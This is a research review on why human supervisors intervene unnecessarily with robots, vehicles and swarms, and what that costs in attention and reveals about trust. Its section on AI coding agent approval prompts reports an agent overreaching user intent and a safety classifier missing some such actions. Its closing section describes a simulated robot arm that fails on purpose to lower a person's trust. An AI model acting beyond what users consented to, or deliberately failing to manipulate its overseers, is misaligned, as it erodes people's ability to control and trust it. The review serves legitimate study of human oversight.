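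With 27 people and four scenarios, there were 108 interventions. Jiang and colleagues treated these as independent observations, since they report 96 degrees of freedom (108 minus 12 group averages). One person's four decisions are likely to resemble each other, so the result for timing (p = 0.006) is less certain than it appears, especially with only five people in the experienced group. For coverage, the same arithmetic implies that the robot ran alone only four times, once per scenario, so the comparison could easily miss a real benefit from the novices' help.

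### What the model leaves out

Unlike the idealised supervisor, who responds only to the vehicle's position and heading, a real supervisor also has to guess what the vehicle has perceived. In the worked example, even someone who knows the turning circle perfectly can't tell from the vehicle's path whether it has detected the obstacle until it is 2.65 units away from it. Since the vehicles detect four obstacles in five, about four in five removals made before that point will be unneeded, whatever the supervisor's reason for making them.

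Supervisors could wait to see whether the vehicle turns, but this would leave them very little time to act. After the turn is due, the vehicle takes 0.55 units of time to cover the remaining 1.65 units of distance. If a unit of time is a second, the supervisor has about half a second to notice that the turn hasn't begun and remove the obstacle, perhaps while watching other vehicles. Acting early may therefore be a sensible allowance for slow reactions. In data on interventions, this allowance would look just like a margin.

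Drivers face the same uncertainty, and it is sometimes justified. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of these, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the car's logged signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. The recordings don't show which component was responsible, or whether the manufacturer's own controller had the right information. A driver has even less information and can only watch whether the car slows down.

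High stakes should also make people step in sooner. The worse a crash would be compared with a wasted intervention, the less evidence of danger a sensible supervisor needs before acting. The Berkeley model has no term for how bad a crash would be, so any effect of the stakes would appear as a larger margin. A large margin could therefore reflect either timidity or a sound response to a dangerous job.

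Fear of blame may also lead supervisors to step in too soon, even when the stakes for everyone else are low. It is hard to prove that braking was unnecessary, while a crash leaves plenty of evidence that the supervisor failed to act. A supervisor who expects to be blamed for a crash but not for needless braking has a reason to brake whenever in doubt.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments by McPherson and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues can't test them. In the first, every participant lost the same number of points for a crash, and the second varied neither the consequences of failure nor who would be held responsible. More generally, there is little research on why drivers take over, as *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, points out.

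A stopped system seems to prompt supervisors to step in. After one run, a novice in the tunnel study said they could have stepped in sooner because the robot hadn't moved for some time. The novice may have been uncomfortable watching a machine do nothing, or may have inferred that it was stuck. That inference is reasonable for somebody who doesn't know how long the robot normally takes to plan its next move. Telling them would correct the inference, but the discomfort might persist.

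### When waiting improves the result

Research on robot swarms shows that stepping in too early can worsen the result as well as waste the supervisor's effort. A swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours, and it needs time to settle after every command. Researchers call it "neglect benevolence" when the operator gets a better result by waiting before giving the next command.

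A simplified example with a single robot shows how this can happen. The robot starts at position 0 and heads for position 10, slowing as it approaches so that its speed in units per second always equals the distance left. The operator now wants it at position 4. If the operator redirects it immediately, it slows down on the way to the new target and takes 3.7 seconds to get within 0.1 of it. If the operator waits half a second, the robot is still moving fast when it reaches position 4, and a command at that moment stops it there. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and showed how to calculate the best moment to act.

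In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) looked for the effect in people. They asked 21 participants to guide 40 simulated robots around an open area to find targets. Each robot received a new heading with a random error, which it corrected by repeatedly averaging its heading with those of its neighbours. A new command sent before the headings had converged brought the errors back.

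In one condition, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and its response took another 10 seconds to appear on the screen. The delay forced operators to be patient. They gave an average of 17.8 commands, compared with 27.8 without the delay, and the swarm held together better, scoring 0.111 instead of 0.084 on a measure of how well connected the robots were. Operators who often switched on a rule that kept the robots at set distances from each other had swarms that strayed further from the intended heading. Walker and colleagues attribute this to operators applying the rule too early and too often.

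But the harm to the swarm's coordination didn't clearly reduce performance on the task. Participants found more targets without the delay (19.9 on average) than with it (16.7), and those who often used the spacing rule found about as many as those who seldom did. Tighter control and a more cohesive swarm each had advantages, and operators could do well with either.

Later work supports the idea that people tend to act too soon even when nothing dangerous is happening. *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* (Li, Nam and colleagues) summarises earlier findings that people can learn roughly when to switch a swarm from one behaviour to another, but almost always switch before the best moment. This tendency can be at least partly corrected. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that displays of the robots'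 progress towards agreement could improve people's performance.

The damage a mistaken command does also depends on how much power the operator has. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated an operator who kept sending a swarm towards a good site without knowing that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots under a weak form of control, but at least 80% under a stronger form.

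The swarm operators were mostly giving new directions rather than rescuing robots that seemed to be failing, so these studies don't show how often a supervisor's false positives cause harm. They do show that intervening early isn't always safe, because in a system that is still settling, it can undo progress the supervisor can't see.

### Telling the causes apart in the records

Before looking for causes, a reviewer should remove the interventions that need no psychological explanation. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers that drivers made to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, which left 6,206 of their 16,446 recordings. If the video and the log don't match on what was ahead of the car, the reviewer should set the case aside rather than treat it as the driver's misjudgement.

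The reviewer also needs to know when the takeover started. The first press of the pedal is a better marker of when the driver decided to step in than the time the system registered as disengaged. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before that time, though the typical difference was under a tenth of a second and rarely matters on its own.

Several interventions may also have a single cause. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who pressed the accelerator four times in a row as the car slowed for two successive speed limits. The driver said the car should have slowed down later and more smoothly. A simple count would include four interventions, although the driver had only one complaint.

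The most direct way to find out why a supervisor stepped in is to ask them. Schwager and colleagues collected spoken explanations from commuters, covering what the driver did, the situation, why the driver acted and what the car should have done instead. The last is especially useful, because "I wanted it to brake sooner" and "I thought it hadn't seen the lorry" call for different remedies. People can misremember or justify themselves, though, so the reviewer should compare their reasons with patterns in the log.

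The location of interventions can help explain them. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues report that individual drivers consistently stepped in at a few particular curves but not at similar curves elsewhere. A driver who generally underestimated the car's ability to corner would be expected to step in at all of them, so a better explanation is something about those particular places or how the driver likes to take them.

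Near passes can distinguish a supervisor with a false belief from one who wants a wide margin. The two supervisors who both step in at a distance of 3 on a head-on approach respond differently to a vehicle on a line that will clear the obstacle's edge by 0.1 units. The one who overestimates the turning circle but wants no margin does not intervene, because the vehicle will miss the obstacle without turning. The one who knows the true turning circle but wants 0.24 units of clearance steps in shortly before the vehicle passes.

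Other causes should leave their own traces, and for most of them there is a change that would test the explanation:

| Possible cause | Pattern to look for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Underrating what the system can do | Early interventions on collision courses but not on near passes | Let the supervisor watch the system handle such cases alone |
| Wanting a wide margin | Interventions on near passes too | Ask how much clearance the supervisor wants |
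| Noisy judgement | Widely varying timing in near-identical cases | Show the same person the same recording several times |
| Not knowing what the system has perceived | Interventions just before the system's first visible reaction | Display what the system has detected |
| High stakes or fear of blame | Earlier interventions when failure costs more, with the same motion | Vary the cost of failure, or who must answer for it |
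| Unease at a stopped system | Interventions a fairly constant time after it stops | Display why it has stopped and when it will move |
| Personal preference | Repeated interventions at the same places, without any danger | Ask what the system should have done |

Low trust doesn't have a row because it could produce several of these patterns, including early interventions of every kind.

The tests matter because one intervention can have several causes. A driver may be unsure whether the car has detected a lorry, dislike late braking and fear being blamed for a crash, all at once. If early interventions fall by half when the reviewer displays what the car has detected, uncertainty about detection probably accounted for about half of them under those conditions. The reviewer should also count missed interventions before and after the change, since a display that reassures drivers could lead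 them to wait when they ought to brake.

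## Working out what unneeded interventions cost in attention

An unneeded intervention takes up more of a supervisor's time than the act itself. Before stopping a delivery robot, a supervisor has to notice that something looks wrong, leave another task and work out what is happening around the robot. Afterwards, they have to find their place in the earlier task. If the robot would have coped without help, all of this time is wasted.

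### Where the time goes

If a supervisor intervenes 40 times an hour, and each intervention takes 45 seconds from noticing the problem to fully resuming the earlier task, interventions take up 30 minutes of every hour. If 40% of them are unneeded, the supervisor loses 16 × 45 seconds, or 12 minutes an hour. The table breaks down the 45 seconds using invented but plausible figures.

| Part of the intervention | Seconds each time | Minutes an hour lost to the 16 unneeded ones |
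|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something looks wrong | 5 | 1.3 |
| Switching to the system | 5 | 1.3 |
| Understanding the scene | 15 | 4.0 |
| Acting | 10 | 2.7 |
| Returning to the earlier task | 10 | 2.7 |
| Total | 45 | 12.0 |

The supervisor saves all 12 minutes only if nothing about the system worries them. Someone who looks at the robot and decides to leave it alone has still noticed a possible problem, switched attention to it, understood the scene and gone back to work. They save only the 10 seconds of acting each time, or 2.7 minutes an hour, and they may lose that saving if they wait to see what happens. In the Australian tunnel study, one participant gave a stuck robot 10 to 20 seconds to free itself. Anyone who watches for that long spends at least as much time as they would have spent acting. Telling supervisors to hold back will therefore probably save much less attention than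 the drop in interventions suggests.

Unneeded interventions can also delay needed ones. If problems arise at random times and the supervisor deals with them in turn, queueing theory gives the average wait for attention as

average wait = ρS ÷ 2(1 − ρ),

where S is the time each intervention takes and ρ is the share of the supervisor's time that interventions take up. With S at 45 seconds and ρ at 50%, the average wait is 22.5 seconds. Without the unneeded interventions, ρ falls to 30% and the wait to just under 10 seconds. Removing 40% of the interventions cuts the wait by more than half, which could matter a great deal to a robot that is slowly sliding towards a drop.

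### How many systems one person can supervise

A common starting point for this question is the fan-out model, which Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, attribute to Olsen and Wood. The model needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor then spends on it. While one robot works unattended, the supervisor can attend to others, so in its simplest form the model gives

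maximum number of robots = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If each robot works for 300 seconds between 45-second interventions, one supervisor can handle at most 7.7 robots, or seven whole robots. If 40% of those interventions are unneeded, each robot needs help only once every 575 seconds instead of every 345, and skipping the unneeded ones raises the limit to 12. If the supervisor still inspects the robot every time but doesn't act when no help is needed, the limit rises only to eight.

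Both figures are too optimistic because several robots can need help at the same time. Bahodi and colleagues describe a later version of the model that adds waiting time, including how long a robot spends in the queue and how long the supervisor takes to regain awareness of the situation. This reduced the number of vehicles one operator could manage by 36% to 67%, which would cut the seven robots in the example to between two and four.

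An operator's average load can look low even when robots often have to wait for help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots difficult manipulation tasks, estimates this load as the number of robots multiplied by intervention time and divided by running time. On the test-tube task, one robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds, so ten robots would occupy the operator 30.8% of the time. The three other tasks gave loads of 8.5% to 23.6%. At 30.8%, a robot that needed help would find the operator busy with another robot roughly a quarter of the time. *Reverse to Advance* warns that a low average doesn't rule out long waits or many simultaneous alerts, and its figures for ten robots are extrapolated from measurements of one.

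In experiments with several robots, adding more eventually makes the result worse. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2010), 16 people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots that collected objects from a building. Each mission lasted eight minutes, and the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. Scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, operators tended to send in more robots than they could manage, then spent the last minute recalling robots that had collected nothing. They could have avoided this by leaving some robots idle, but only three people did.

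Saving a few seconds per interaction substantially improved the teams' performance. Operators had to find a city on a map every time a robot picked up an object. Before a second study, the researchers upgraded a computer, which happened to make the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive and cut the average search from 20 seconds to 15.

In *Introducing ROADS*, a 2025 study of remote operation of automated vehicles, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues asked 23 people to guide simulated cars through roadworks. One to four cars requested help at the same moment, and participants had two minutes to deal with them all. Participants' average rating of their workload on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire scored here out of 20, rose from 5.50 with one request to 7.77 with two, 8.85 with three and 9.54 with four. They also missed more requests and left cars waiting longer when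 more cars asked for help at once.

The method of guiding the cars affected workload almost as much as the number of cars did. Workload averaged 6.06 when participants chose between paths that the car suggested, and 9.74 when they drew the path with the mouse. An unneeded intervention therefore takes much less effort with some controls than with others. The participants were novices with an average age of 24. They answered requests rather than deciding for themselves when to step in, so the scores don't include the effort of monitoring.

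A control centre can split an intervention between people. In the *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), a fleet manager watches many vehicles for anomalies and passes problems to a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. The fleet manager can then go straight back to monitoring, but the remote operator has to understand each scene from scratch using video, vehicle data and maps. If the fleet manager passes on a problem that the vehicle would have solved, the mistake takes up both people's time.

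The number of vehicles per employee at a real company is a poor guide to how many one person can watch. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) gives a figure of about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* compares this with a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43. But these agents respond to requests from the cars and don't monitor 43 vehicles each. Futurism also notes that Waymo hasn't disclosed how often the cars need help, and without that figure outsiders can't calculate the agents' workload. The lack of information goes beyond Waymo. A report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes companies' reliance on remote workers as largely unknown to the public before he wrote to seven of them in 2026.

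A supervisor can handle many more robots by directing the group instead of each robot. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. But the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. A supervisor this close to overload has little attention to spare for unneeded interventions.

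### Supervising a robot while doing something else

Many supervisors also have work of their own. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied this by adding a second task to the shelf-picking experiment with the simulated robot arm. On an adjacent screen, participants had to keep the cursor inside a moving ball for a total of five seconds. Their tracking score was five seconds divided by the time they took, and the goal was at least 75%, which meant finishing in under 6.7 seconds.

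Eleven college students took part, each completing 60 trials in about an hour. In half the trials, the difficult ones, an obstacle blocked the arm's direct path to the object. The arm succeeded in 75% of the difficult trials and 96% of the easy ones. It also requested help at random, in 30% of the difficult trials and 10% of the easy ones.

Participants missed the tracking goal every time they interrupted the robot, whereas across all trials they reached it 90% of the time with a slow ball and 78% with a faster one. The design made this large effect hard to avoid, because someone who takes the joystick to fetch an object will struggle to finish tracking within 6.7 seconds. The experiment confirms that interrupting the robot makes people worse at their own task, but it doesn't show how much worse they would be in a job with looser deadlines.

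Some of the poor tracking may also have come before the interruption, if people who were worried about the robot watched it instead of the ball and then interrupted it. The model that Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted to their data is consistent with this. For a difficult object and a trust level of 7, it gives a 13% chance of interruption if the participant's engagement with tracking is 8 out of 10, and a 43% chance if it is 4.

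Having to return to the tracking task seems to have lowered participants' scores only slightly. In the model's estimates, tracking scores after a trial in which the robot had failed or the participant had interrupted it were 2 to 3 percentage points lower in three of the four combinations of ball speed and robot action, and slightly higher in the fourth. The model groups failures with interruptions, so it's unclear from these estimates how much of the effect came from interrupting.

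People interrupted less when they had a second task, at a rate of 0.095 compared with 0.173 in the earlier study, where participants only supervised the robot. Mangalindan and Srivastava suggest that this is because participants divided their attention. Differences in participants or procedure between the two studies could also have contributed. The lower rate also doesn't show that people judged better, because someone who is busy tracking a ball may overlook real failures as well as false ones.

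After each trial, participants rated their trust in the robot on an 11-point scale. The average was 7.37 after the robot succeeded, 7.03 after it asked for help, 6.6 after it failed and 6.17 after the participant interrupted it. People who already distrust the robot are more likely to interrupt, so these averages don't show that interrupting damages trust more than watching the robot fail. In a fitted model that accounts for trust before each trial, someone who starts at 7 falls to about 6.3 after interrupting and about 6.0 after seeing the robot fail with a difficult object.

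Mangalindan and Srivastava then used their model to choose when the robot should ask for help. The robot never asked for help with easy objects. With difficult ones, it asked when the supervisor's engagement with tracking was low, or when their trust was low for their level of engagement. Five people supervised this robot and another that always tried to collect the object itself, for 30 trials each. They interrupted the robot that asked for help 16 times in total and the other 23 times. The median score, which combined both tasks, was 65.75 with the robot that asked for help and 57 with the other.

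With only five participants, a difference of seven interruptions could easily be due to chance. Responding to a request also requires joystick work, so fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean less work. Requests do allow better timing, because the robot stops and waits, so the supervisor can finish tracking before helping. A supervisor who thinks the robot is about to fail has to stop tracking immediately.

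### Counting interventions or measuring strain

McPherson and colleagues used the number of interventions as a proxy for strain. They conclude from the drop in false positives that cognitive load can be reduced, but they did not ask about workload in any of their questionnaires.

Strain can rise while the number of interventions stays the same or falls. In the shelf-picking experiments, people who had a second task interrupted the robot less. A manager who judged workload by counting interruptions would have concluded that they had the easier job.

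Bahodi and colleagues measured how often people intervened and how heavy a load they reported. Participants watched three or six simulated robots follow planned routes, with or without a warning when one strayed. Every five seconds a robot began to drift off course, and six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant redirected it first. The 21 people in the analysis reported a heavier load with six robots than with three, and without warnings than with them. How often they redirected robots didn't differ significantly between the conditions. A study this small could miss a modest difference, but the number of redirections clearly tracked load less closely than people's own ratings did.

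The same experiment shows that people can make fewer unneeded interventions when their attention is scarce. In three of the four conditions, the median share of deviations that robots corrected themselves was zero, because people almost always stepped in first. With six robots and no warnings, the share rose to 18%, but the median number of robots that stopped altogether was two, compared with zero when there were warnings. People gave the robots more chance to recover because they could no longer keep up, and some of the robots failed. Whether the early redirections in the other conditions were unneeded depends on the standard. A straying robot earned only half the normal points, so a quick correction could raise the score even if the robot would have recovered.

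Workload also depends on what the person was doing just before. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms and asked which colour of drone had disappeared. When the swarm had just become slightly smaller, participants tended to report equal or higher workload than when its size hadn't changed, though their accuracy was much the same. The effects were modest and vanished after large changes in size. If the same holds for interventions, a supervisor might not feel relief as soon as they become less frequent.

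Better measures of strain exist, though each has a weakness.

| Measure | What the researcher records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary task | Performance on a task that competes for attention, such as tracking a ball | Adds to the load and can change how often people intervene |
| Workload questionnaire | Ratings of effort and demand after each condition, as in NASA-TLX | Depends on memory and can't isolate a single intervention |
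| Gaze | Where the supervisor looks, and for how long | Looking at something doesn't guarantee understanding it |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate variability, pupil size or brain activity | Respond to things other than workload |

A secondary task is probably the most useful way to measure how much attention unneeded interventions take, because it can show what the supervisor loses from one moment to the next. A researcher could repeat the Berkeley experiment with a simple second task and compare performance on it after needed interventions, after unneeded ones and in quiet periods. A questionnaire after each team would show whether people also feel the difference. Gaze data could help to break the lost attention into its parts. Colley and colleagues, for instance, found that participants with several requests spent more than a quarter of their viewing time on a panel showing a vehicle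 they weren't currently guiding.

### When the supervisor has too little to do

Some unneeded interventions may partly make up for the attention they take by keeping the supervisor alert. A supervisor who rarely acts could become bored, stop watching closely and lose track of what the systems are doing. When a system needs help, the supervisor may then respond late or not at all, as on the *Royal Majesty*.

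Too much work and too little both seem harmful. Hunt and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that too little work can reduce engagement and vigilance. They also cite a drone-control study in which people did better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant. Bahodi and colleagues point to complacency, a term first used for pilots who didn't monitor their aircraft's subsystems carefully enough.

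Crandall and colleagues' second study offers a measurement of lost awareness. Twelve people supervised eight robots in three ways: they chose which robot to help next, chose with the computer's recommendations, or let the computer choose. Each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer when the computer chose than when people chose for themselves. The researchers attribute this partly to people needing more time to understand the situation of a robot they hadn't picked. The computer's choices were meant to improve the score, but scores didn't differ significantly between the three methods.

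In the example at the start of this section, a delay of 1.6 seconds per intervention would barely affect the time saved. Without the 16 unneeded interventions, the supervisor would still make 24 an hour, so the delays would total 38 seconds. Each would have to take 30 seconds longer to cancel out the 12 minutes saved. The more serious risk is that the supervisor misses a failure, and an experiment with eight-minute missions can't show how often that would happen over a long shift. Its participants were also busy throughout, so it shows a loss of awareness but doesn't show that inactivity reduces vigilance.

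Unneeded interventions are a poor way to keep supervisors alert, even if they need something to do. A supervisor who steps in too soon rarely finds out that the system would have worked without help, so the experience doesn't teach them to recognise real trouble. Drills with staged failures and false alarms would let them practise and find out afterwards whether they were right.

### Approval prompts from AI coding agents

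Frequent action doesn't guarantee attention either. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, by default asks the user for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic says the constant clicking leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

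Although approving a prompt isn't an intervention, it uses attention in the same way. If a programmer receives 60 prompts an hour and spends ten seconds on each, the prompts take ten minutes, and more than nine of those minutes go to actions the programmer allows anyway. The programmer can save time by reading less carefully, but that makes the check less useful.

The 93% approval rate doesn't show how careless people are, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of the proposed actions if that share were harmless. To measure fatigue, a researcher would need to know how many harmful actions people approve, and whether they approve more of them as the session goes on.

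Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, hands most of these decisions to software. Reading files and editing project files need no approval. For riskier actions, such as most shell commands, an AI classifier compares the action with what the user asked for. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't sway it towards approving an action.

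Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
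| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. A 17% miss rate on 52 cases is about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

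A needless block takes little of the user's attention because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. The system stops and prompts the user only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. Under manual approval, every prompt takes up the user's time, whether or not the action is risky.

Whether auto mode is safer than manual approval depends on how carefully the user would have read the prompts, and Anthropic gives no miss rate for human reviewers. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned off approval prompts, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully. It also says auto mode is not a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

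## Judging what an intervention says about trust

A supervisor who keeps stopping a robot that would have coped may have reasons other than distrust. They may be impatient or prefer another way of doing the job. Even if they step in because they expect a failure, their decision may depend more on how serious a failure would be, how confident they are in their own skill or how poorly they can see the scene than on how well they expect the robot to perform. A manager who has ruled out these explanations still needs to know the robot's record to tell whether the supervisor trusts it too little or as much as it deserves.

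Researchers use interventions to measure trust anyway, partly because questionnaires also have problems. Rezaei Khavas notes that participants may shape their answers to suit the experimenter, and that people report more trust when nothing is at risk than they show when something is at risk. Counting how often people take over from a robot avoids both problems. The main drawback is that the researcher has to decide beforehand that taking over represents distrust.

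### Pilots who preferred to fly

Test pilots sometimes take the controls for reasons that have little to do with expecting a failure. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests of a small aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Pilots sometimes taxied by hand because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they would have. In tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft, they accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control.

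In Wang and colleagues' model of these decisions, the pilot takes over when a threshold set by risk and workload rises above the pilot's trust. A pilot whose trust stays the same may therefore leave the aircraft alone in cruise and take over during landing. During take-off, the test pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the software.

The model explains why one pilot behaves differently in different phases of a flight, but it is hard to prove wrong. In the model, impatience while taxiing raises the threshold, and a researcher could explain any other intervention the same way. The evidence is also partly circular. Two pilots and three engineers estimated their trust afterwards from recordings that showed, among other things, when the pilots had disengaged the software, so these estimates can't independently show that low trust leads to disengagement.

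Interventions also depend on what a supervisor can see. In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of driving systems that fail without warning, drivers took over successfully less often at night than by day, and had more time to spare in visible scenarios than in invisible ones. Visibility also matters in the Berkeley obstacle task, where the teams of vehicles differed in how far they stayed from obstacles. When a vehicle turns away earlier, the supervisor can tell sooner that it has detected the obstacle, and so could make fewer unneeded removals without trusting the vehicles any more.

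### The wine glass and the bottles

An experiment can hold many of these factors fixed. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), people and a robot arm cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the arm started towards an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves. Picking it up always worked and always scored zero, so people's confidence in their own skill had little effect on whether they intervened.

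To build a model of trust, the researchers collected usable data from 222 people who watched videos of the arm online. In one round of data collection the arm always succeeded, and in another it was very likely to fail. Before the task and after each object, participants answered four questions about how predictable and dependable the arm was, how well it would cope in future and how much they trusted it overall. The average of the four answers was the trust score θ, which ranged from 1 to 7.

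The model has one equation for how trust changes and two for how people act on it. The next trust score is αθ + β plus random noise, where θ is the current score and α and β depend on what just happened. In the fitted model, trust rose when the arm succeeded and fell when it failed, and the fall was steeper when trust was high. After an intervention, trust stayed the same or dropped slightly.

The person's belief b that the arm will succeed with a particular object then depends on trust:

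b = S(γθ + η), where S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function S turns any number into a probability, and γ and η are fitted separately for each kind of object. Finally, the chance that the person leaves the arm alone is

S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure).

A worked example shows how much an intervention can reveal. One person thinks the arm has a 90% chance of success with any object, and another puts it at 60%. The glass earns three points if the arm clears it and loses nine if it breaks, while a bottle earns one point and costs nothing if dropped. The model gives these chances of intervening:

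| Object | Person who expects 90% success | Person who expects 60% success |
|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 14% | 86% |
| Bottle | 29% | 35% |

Suppose an observer thinks either of the two people is equally likely to be at the table. If the person takes the glass, the probability that it is the doubtful one rises from 50% to 86%. If the person takes a bottle, it rises only to 55%. An intervention is therefore strong evidence about trust when the stakes make trust matter, but otherwise it is very weak evidence. The formula gives even somebody who is certain of success a 27% chance of taking the bottle, because it treats every choice as partly random.

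The arm's software infers trust in a similar way. It can't observe trust directly, so it keeps a probability for each of the seven trust levels and updates these probabilities from what the person does and how the arm performs. It then chooses the next object to maximize the expected score over the whole task. Engineers call this framework a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

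Chen and colleagues found that people stepped in most often for the glass, less often for the can and least often for the bottles. They also stepped in less as their trust rose, especially for the glass. But a model without trust, which assumed a fixed belief about each object, fitted the choices nearly as well. Its log-likelihood, a measure of fit on which higher is better, was −156.40, compared with −153.37 for the trust model. The trust model also has at least three more adjustable numbers. Akaike's information criterion, a standard correction, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each adjustable number. This would make the two models about equal if both scores come from the data used to fit them.

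### Starting with the bottles

Stronger evidence comes from changing what people see before they decide about the glass. Chen and colleagues compared two robots that handled the same objects in different orders. One ignored trust and took the most valuable object first, starting with the glass, then the can and finally the bottles. The other used the trust model and began with the bottles, leaving the glass until last. Each participant worked with only one robot. In the online version, 201 people watched videos, and in the laboratory 20 people worked with a real arm.

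| Object | Reduction in interventions, online | Reduction in interventions, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Can | 54% | 100% |
| Wine glass | 31% | 71% |

Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention was unneeded, but intervening could still be reasonable. Given the points at stake, anyone who thought the arm had less than a 75% chance of succeeding with the glass could expect to score more by intervening. People who faced the glass first had no earlier attempts by which to judge the arm.

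The laboratory percentages are based on very few decisions. With ten people per group and one glass each, a 71% reduction must be a drop from seven interventions to two. An exact test on those counts gives p = 0.07. The total score, which also reflects the other objects, differed more clearly between the groups, both in the laboratory (p = 0.004) and online (p = 0.006).

Payoffs were the same for both groups, so the difference must come from the order of the objects and what people had seen before deciding. Growing trust is the obvious explanation, but habit could have contributed. Someone who has let the arm continue four times may do so a fifth time without much thought, while someone facing their first decision may want to try intervening. To test for habit, another group could watch someone else work with the arm on the bottles before deciding about the glass. If they intervened as rarely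 as people who had worked through the bottles themselves, habit would be a less likely explanation.

Surprisingly, average trust didn't differ significantly between people who worked with the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that a success raises trust more when it comes early. People who let the arm take the glass at the start saw an impressive success, and their large gains in trust could have offset the lack of gains among people who intervened. An average over the whole task also hides how much people trusted the arm when it reached for the glass, and the explanation depends on trust at that moment. Still, two groups with very different numbers of interventions had similar average trust, which makes it harder to infer trust from a count of interventions.

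### How distrust can keep itself going

Intervening can preserve the distrust that caused it, because a supervisor who takes the glass never sees the arm move it safely. In the worked example, if the arm handled only wine glasses, the doubtful person would see the outcome of about one attempt in seven, and the confident person about six in seven. The doubtful person, who has more to learn about the arm, would therefore learn roughly six times more slowly.

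Too much trust is easier to correct than too little. A supervisor who leaves an unreliable robot alone will eventually see it fail and can lower their expectations, though perhaps after an expensive accident.

The fitted trust equations support part of this loop, since trust rose after successes but not after interruptions. Mangalindan and colleagues' model of the shelf-picking task implies a stronger version. They label every interruption a "faulty" experience, even if the robot would have succeeded, because the supervisor believed it would fail. This may describe how the supervisor feels, but the model then can't separate the effect of interrupting from that of watching a real failure. The self-reported ratings from the later version of that experiment also fell after interruptions.

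Supervisors can escape the loop. People who intervened on the glass at the start of the table-clearing task could still watch the arm clear the bottles, which may be another reason the two groups' average trust was similar. A supervisor may also learn about successes without watching them. In the model from *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023), trust goes up if the supervisor doesn't monitor the robot and later finds the job done. The loop is therefore most likely to last where every case has high stakes and nobody tells the supervisor what would have happened without the intervention.

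### A robot that fails on purpose

More trust isn't always better. Chen and colleagues also worked out the arm's best plan if it had a 90% chance of failing with the glass, so the person should step in. If the arm couldn't fail deliberately, the best plan was to start with the glass, since people are most likely to intervene at the beginning.

They then gave the arm the option of failing on purpose and made clearing a bottle less valuable. In the resulting plan, the arm tries the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person takes the can, trust is already low and the arm doesn't need to reduce it. If the person lets the arm continue, it deliberately fails with the bottles before reaching for the glass. By then, according to the model, the person will probably intervene.

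Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan designed to maximise trust. The large number of runs makes the difference statistically clear within the simulation, but nobody tested the plan on people in these experiments, so the results can't show whether real people would react to the failures as the model predicts.

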